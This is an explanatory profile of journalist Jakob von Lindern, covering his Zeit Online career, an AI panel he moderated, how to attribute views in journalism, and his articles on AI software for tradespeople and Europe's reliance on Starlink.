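# Jakob von Lindern's reporting on AI companies and AI risk for Zeit Online

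## Jakob von Lindern's career and role at Zeit Online

Jakob von Lindern is a German technology journalist. Since March 2021 he has worked as a writer and editor at Zeit Online, the digital newsroom of the weekly DIE ZEIT. The newsroom's pages now carry the name DIE ZEIT. He also moderates public discussions about technology. His subjects include artificial intelligence and the companies that build it. Readers looking for his own views on AI have to separate them from the opinions he reports, and much of an editor's or moderator's work shows no personal opinion.

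### Training and posts

Most public information about von Lindern's career comes from a short biography, Worldcrunch's *Jakob Von Lindern*. Worldcrunch published English translations of articles from DIE ZEIT and other newspapers, including two of his from 2025. He started at about sixteen at the Nordbayerischer Kurier, the daily paper in Bayreuth. He then studied economics and political science in Cologne and Istanbul, and trained at the Cologne School of Journalism while still at university. He later spent five years in the school's management, where he was responsible for digital training.

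As a freelancer, he wrote for the business daily Handelsblatt, for t3n, a magazine about the digital economy, and for DIE ZEIT. He often worked with colleagues from the journalists' office JP4, and mostly covered "how the Internet is changing the world", as Worldcrunch put it. At least at the start, his name was Jakob Struller, and early articles may carry that byline, so a search for his present name alone could miss them.

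At Zeit Online he was acting head of a department from January to November 2023 and then became its deputy head. Worldcrunch did not name the department, but it was probably digital news, given what he writes about. If so, he ran the desk in the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, when generative AI became a general news subject. The desk may also have covered other subjects. *Sven Stockrahm*, an undated author note from the publisher Beltz, describes another Zeit Online editor as deputy head of the "knowledge and digital section", so at some point the newsroom had a single department for both fields.

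Von Lindern was deputy head for some period after November 2023, and it is plausible but unconfirmed that he still is in late 2026. The undated biography says he has been deputy head "since then", meaning since November 2023. The later of the two translated articles appeared in November 2025. Worldcrunch has since announced its closure, so nobody is likely to correct the page if he has moved on.

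In a German newsroom, a department head (*Ressortleiter*) typically decides what the desk covers, assigns stories and edits drafts, and a deputy shares these tasks. Von Lindern has therefore probably worked on many articles that he did not sign. These articles do not count as his opinion, since an editor can judge a colleague's article about an AI company fit to publish and still disagree with its conclusions.

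### Work as a moderator

The speaker page *Jakob von Lindern*, from WeAreDevelopers, a company that runs a large annual congress for programmers, describes him as a "ZEIT ONLINE moderator exploring how humans and AI work together", whose work examines how the two can build "effective, lasting partnerships in the modern workplace". The wording is the organiser's, so the optimism it suggests may not be his own. It also closely follows the title of a panel he took part in, "Collaborative Intelligence: The Human & AI Partnership", and whoever wrote the profile may have had little else to go on.

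That panel was part of the company's World Congress 2024, held at Messe Berlin from 17 to 19 July with more than 15,000 visitors (WeAreDevelopers, 2024). WeAreDevelopers' *Videos* lists the session among the main-stage recordings. The recording runs for just under 32 minutes and went online on 20 August 2024. Von Lindern shared the stage with Prashanth Chandrasekar, chief executive of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers; Demetris Cheatham, chief of staff to the chief executive of GitHub, where programmers store and share code; and the machine-learning engineer Alejandro Saucedo. The catalogue lists all four as speakers, but von Lindern presumably chaired the discussion, since the organiser elsewhere calls him a moderator.

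WeAreDevelopers divided the recording of Chandrasekar, Saucedo and colleagues' *Collaborative Intelligence* into seven chapters and summarised each. According to the summaries, the panellists begin with their own recent uses of generative AI, such as planning a trip or automating a script. They then discuss GitHub's Copilot, which generates code, and Stack Overflow's OverflowAI, which supplies knowledge relevant to the task, and the case for treating the two products as complements rather than rivals.

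A chapter on trust follows. Many developers had experimented with AI tools, but only 40% trusted the output, and the panel treated this as the reason why broad adoption had stalled. The number goes back to the 2024 developer survey, which Chandrasekar also presented in a talk of his own. (In its catalogue WeAreDevelopers turned it into the share of developers who "fully trust" AI-generated code, a stronger condition than the one in either set of chapter summaries.)

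The longest chapter, at about seven minutes, covers fear and practical risks: who is responsible for code that an AI wrote, what to do about hallucinations (false output that looks plausible), and new openings for cyberattacks. The proposed remedy is guardrails within organisations. None of the seven chapters is about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. This is unsurprising at a congress for programmers and is not evidence that von Lindern thinks the subject unimportant.

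In the remaining chapters, the panel discussed "Knowledge as a Service", a scheme that uses human expertise from communities like Stack Overflow to make up for AI's weaknesses. They also discussed how programmers might spend less time fixing syntax and more time thinking about whole systems. The session ended with the hope that AI will make it easier to become a developer and help create a more diverse community of one billion developers. An older summary of Chandrasekar and colleagues covers much the same topics and adds the idea of AI supporting human creativity.

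Neither summary attributes any remarks to von Lindern. Several of the main ideas clearly belong to the guests or their employers. Stack Overflow had a commercial interest in arguing that AI needs curated human knowledge, and Cheatham appeared in a separate session called "The Road to One Billion Developers". The panel's hopeful tone therefore seems to come from the guests. As chair, von Lindern may have shared it or challenged it throughout the half-hour discussion.

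Worldcrunch and WeAreDevelopers mention no newsletter or podcast among his activities.

### Reported views and stated positions

Written journalism has a similar problem of attribution, though an article's form helps somewhat. A news report is the weakest evidence of what its writer believes. For example, *Anthropic fordert Pause bei Entwicklung von künstlicher Intelligenz* ("Anthropic calls for pause in development of artificial intelligence"), by von Lindern's DIE ZEIT colleague Sales Prado (2026), attributes the demand to the company in its headline. The summary beneath opens with "Nach Ansicht des Entwicklers Anthropic" ("in the view of the developer Anthropic"), so neither the headline nor the summary shows whether Sales Prado wants a pause.

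The next sentence of that summary is easier to misread. It begins "Gesellschaft und Forschung brauchten Zeit" (society and research need time), in order to adapt to new models. The sentence doesn't include "according to Anthropic", but *brauchten* is in the subjunctive here, which German journalists use for reported speech. English has no regular equivalent, so a translator who writes only "society and research need time" turns the company's opinion into the newspaper's. Some of von Lindern's work circulates in English translation, where a sentence that looks like his own judgement may be reported speech in the German.

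An agency report, which a newspaper takes from a wire service such as dpa and prints without a staff writer's byline, is no evidence of a particular staff journalist's views. An analysis is better evidence than a news report, because its writer weighs the facts and draws conclusions in their own voice. Those conclusions are stated positions, but often narrow ones. A journalist can judge that a company's strategy will fail without having a view on whether it should. A commentary is the best evidence, because readers and writer both understand it as an argument for the writer's opinion. When two journalists share a byline, as von Lindern has done with a colleague, the article's judgements belong to both, and there is usually no way to tell who contributed which.

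Interviews are difficult to use as evidence of a journalist's own views. The answers express the guest's views, however sympathetic the interviewer may seem. The questions show what the journalist thought worth asking, and an introduction sometimes includes the journalist's own judgement. But interviewers routinely raise objections they do not share, because guests give more useful replies when they have to answer an objection. If von Lindern presses an AI executive about safety, he may be worried about safety or only doing the interview properly.

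## What the signed articles and interviews say about AI companies, risk and regulation

The newer of von Lindern's two translated articles is about a Hamburg company that sells AI software to tradespeople. The older one, written with Meike Laaff, is about Ukraine's dependence on Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, and does not discuss AI. Searches found no signed articles on OpenAI, its chatbot ChatGPT or its chief executive Sam Altman, and no published interviews. Neither translated article mentions existential risk, the 2023 open letters that called for a pause in AI development or warned of extinction, or the EU's 2024 AI Act. He may well have written about all of these in German.

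Much of DIE ZEIT's frequent coverage of AI companies is by people other than von Lindern. In June 2026, for example, Benzing (2026) reported in *Anthropic veröffentlicht einen Teil von umstrittenem KI-Modell* that the AI company Anthropic had released a restricted version of its model Mythos, and that German authorities were warning of cyberattacks using it. DIE ZEIT's *OpenAI-Rivale Anthropic schlägt Pause im KI-Wettlauf vor* (2026), on Anthropic's call for a pause in the AI race, names no author and is probably an agency report.

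### AI for tradespeople

*German Craft Meets AI: The Hamburg Startup Changing Manual Labor*, which Worldcrunch published on 13 November 2025, is a short portrait of the company Plancraft, based on von Lindern's conversation with Julian Wiedenhaus, one of its founders. According to the article, AI for now helps people who work with their hands mostly with paperwork, since chatbots cannot do physical tasks such as laying tiles.

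Wiedenhaus founded Plancraft in 2020 with Alexander Noll and Richard Keil. By the time of the article it had more than 100 employees and had just raised 35 million euros from investors. Small craft businesses subscribe to its software and use it to write quotes, log working hours and send messages to employees, in some cases by voice.

Von Lindern's main example is what the trades call a "measurement", in which a tiler visits a customer's bathroom and notes how many square metres need tiles and where there are recesses, corners and edges. The quote and the plan for the job depend on these notes. With Plancraft's app the tiler can dictate them, and a speech model separates the numbers, descriptions and any instructions for colleagues. The software also helps calculate how many tiles the room needs. Another feature answers the phone, records what customers want and drafts quotes, which spares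 the managing director many of the calls.

The article opens with von Lindern's forecast that AI "will shrink the number of office jobs in many sectors". In the English text, he neither hedges this nor gives a source, whereas he writes that AI "is expected" to revolutionise manual labour too, sooner or later. He therefore seems to treat the loss of office jobs as more or less settled. But the forecast is only half a sentence in an introduction, with no number or date, and the German may have been more guarded than the translation.

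Oddly, the product he then describes automates office work. The tiler still lays the tiles, and the software takes over some of the quoting and telephoning. Von Lindern presents this as a relief for an industry badly short of skilled workers, because the software saves time or lets businesses do tasks they would otherwise drop. That is plausible for a small business whose owner does the paperwork in the evening. He does not discuss larger businesses that employ someone to answer the phone and prepare quotes, where the software could remove the kind of job his opening sentence is about.

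Von Lindern's most pointed remark is that, listening to the heads of the big technology companies, one might think AI only has to become more powerful and will then solve every problem "almost magically". Wiedenhaus, by contrast, has to build something that tradespeople want to use. Many of them have little or no software and are reluctant to start using it. They want as many tools as possible from one supplier, and an electrician needs different things from a carpenter. Plancraft's staff therefore spend a lot of time standing next to customers as they use the app. Wiedenhaus describes the job as translation, which has to be good enough to capture the peculiarities of every trade.

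This is a fairly mild criticism of how technology executives talk about progress. Von Lindern does not deny that models will keep improving, and he does not say whether much more powerful AI would be dangerous. The executives could reply that an app can only sort a tiler's dictation if its speech model is good, and that a better model would need less adapting to each trade. That would not fully answer him, because a better model does not help a carpenter who never opens the app. The article does not identify who built Plancraft's speech model, so it is hard to tell how much the company depends on the progress those executives promise.

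But the evidence for his point is thin. He quotes only Wiedenhaus, a founder who sells specialised software and so has an obvious interest in the view that general-purpose AI is not enough. He includes no customer or competitor, gives no figure for the time saved, and doesn't say what happens when the app records a spoken measurement incorrectly, although such an error would carry through to the price.

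Wiedenhaus can also sound much like the executives von Lindern contrasts him with. In an interview with Startup City Hamburg, a site that promotes the city's startups, he named "thinking too small" as his biggest mistake. He said the founders had not believed in the early days that software for tradespeople could become "an international hyper-growth startup". Plancraft now has offices in Amsterdam, Madrid, Milan and Vienna. This does not contradict what he told von Lindern about working closely with customers, but it suggests that the contrast with big technology companies depends partly on which part of the business the article covers.

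### Europe's dependence on Starlink

In *Signal To Ukraine? Inside Europe's Rush For A Starlink Alternative* (Worldcrunch, 10 March 2025), Laaff and von Lindern write that Europe could step in only partly if Ukraine lost access to Starlink. The article mainly explains the alternatives, but it begins with a clear judgement that depending on one company is dangerous.

Ukrainian soldiers use Starlink to communicate, track targets and coordinate drones, often in places where the fighting has destroyed landlines and cell towers. Musk supplied it quickly after Russia's invasion in 2022, and could withdraw it just as quickly. He had already refused to let Ukraine use it to coordinate an attack on the Russian Black Sea Fleet. During talks in early 2025 over a raw materials deal, American officials reportedly threatened to cut Ukraine off. Musk denied this, and according to the article, such threats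 no longer seemed to be under consideration for the moment.

They still conclude that the risks of relying on a private company for a country's defence have become "alarmingly clear", especially when its head is "as unpredictable as Musk". This is the harshest judgement of a technology company in either article. The word "especially" implies that they would also worry about a private supplier with a steadier owner. They do not extend the argument to AI companies.

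The best substitute they found was Eutelsat, a British-French company that acquired the satellite network OneWeb in 2023. OneWeb had just over 600 satellites in low orbit, while Starlink had more than 7,000. Ukraine had an estimated 40,000 mobile Starlink terminals. Eutelsat's chief executive, Eva Berneke, had told Bloomberg that the company could deliver the same number within months, and Eutelsat said it could match Starlink's service across Europe.

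Laaff and von Lindern checked this with Andreas Knopp, a professor of satellite communications at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. Knopp thought OneWeb's low-orbit satellites alone would provide much less bandwidth than Starlink because there are fewer of them. Combined with Eutelsat's geostationary satellites, which orbit at about 35,000 kilometres and keep pace with the Earth's rotation, they might come close to Starlink's performance. But users would then have to choose the right satellite for each purpose, which takes some knowledge.

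A satellite's height also causes delay. A signal takes almost a quarter of a second to reach a geostationary satellite and come back down, compared with less than a hundredth of a second for a OneWeb satellite at 1,200 kilometres, so Knopp considered geostationary satellites less suitable for tracking moving targets. Govsatcom, an EU scheme that pools member states' satellite capacity, has the same weakness, though Knopp thought it worth finding out where such satellites would be good enough.

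The EU's longer-term answer is IRIS², a planned constellation of its own that will cost more than 10 billion euros, most of it public money. The EU launched the project in 2022 but did not sign the contract with an industrial consortium until December 2024, and it does not expect the full network to work before 2030. The authors call this progress slow. They also quote a harsher verdict, "too little, too late". The English version does not name the speaker, who is presumably Andrea Rotter, head of foreign and security policy at the Hanns Seidel Foundation, cited in the preceding paragraph.

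The article ends with Knopp's recommendation that Europe invest in OneWeb now and give Eutelsat state funding. The article itself says only that Eutelsat would "probably" be Europe's best option in an emergency, which is a much weaker claim. It quotes nobody who opposes the subsidy. An opponent could say that it would replace dependence on one private company with dependence on another, less robust one. OneWeb filed for bankruptcy in 2020 and survived because the British government rescued it. When it lost access to Russian launches because of the war, it had to rely on Musk's SpaceX to put its satellites into orbit. Knopp's side could answer that European governments have more influence over a European company, and the article does include Rotter's view that Eutelsat's growth is a step towards European autonomy.

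Some later speakers were less worried about the danger. A French member of the European Parliament told Euronews (2025) in April that Europe had options if Starlink cut the signal that day, above all Govsatcom, which could supplement the missing service from June. He conceded that replacing Starlink's network would take time, and his optimism does not resolve Knopp's objection about moving targets.

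Berneke's comments that month are a better reply to anyone who reads the article as a case for leaving Starlink. Germany was by then funding Eutelsat internet in Ukraine, according to *Exclusive-Germany funds Eutelsat internet in Ukraine as Musk tensions rise*, a Reuters story that Fidelity republished. Berneke had a commercial interest in saying otherwise, but she saw no sense in choosing not to use Starlink as long as it worked. She wanted Ukraine to have a plan B. Laaff and von Lindern would probably not disagree, since they state that no other provider matches Starlink on quality, price or ease of use.

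That assessment has held up well. Via Satellite's *Is Europe Moving Fast Enough to Close its Space Defense Gaps?*, from 2026, puts OneWeb's capacity at roughly a tenth of Starlink's. OneWeb's smallest terminal weighs 9 kilograms, almost ten times as much as a Starlink Mini, and its cheapest costs more than $1,000, against about $450 for the Mini. Buying 40,000 terminals would therefore cost at least $40 million, a small amount compared with the budget for IRIS². Cost is a bigger problem for one-way attack drones, because every mission destroys a terminal and Ukraine uses hundreds of long-range strike drones a day. Specialist European manufacturers have begun making terminals for drones, but Via Satellite reports that they cannot yet make them cheaply enough or in large numbers.
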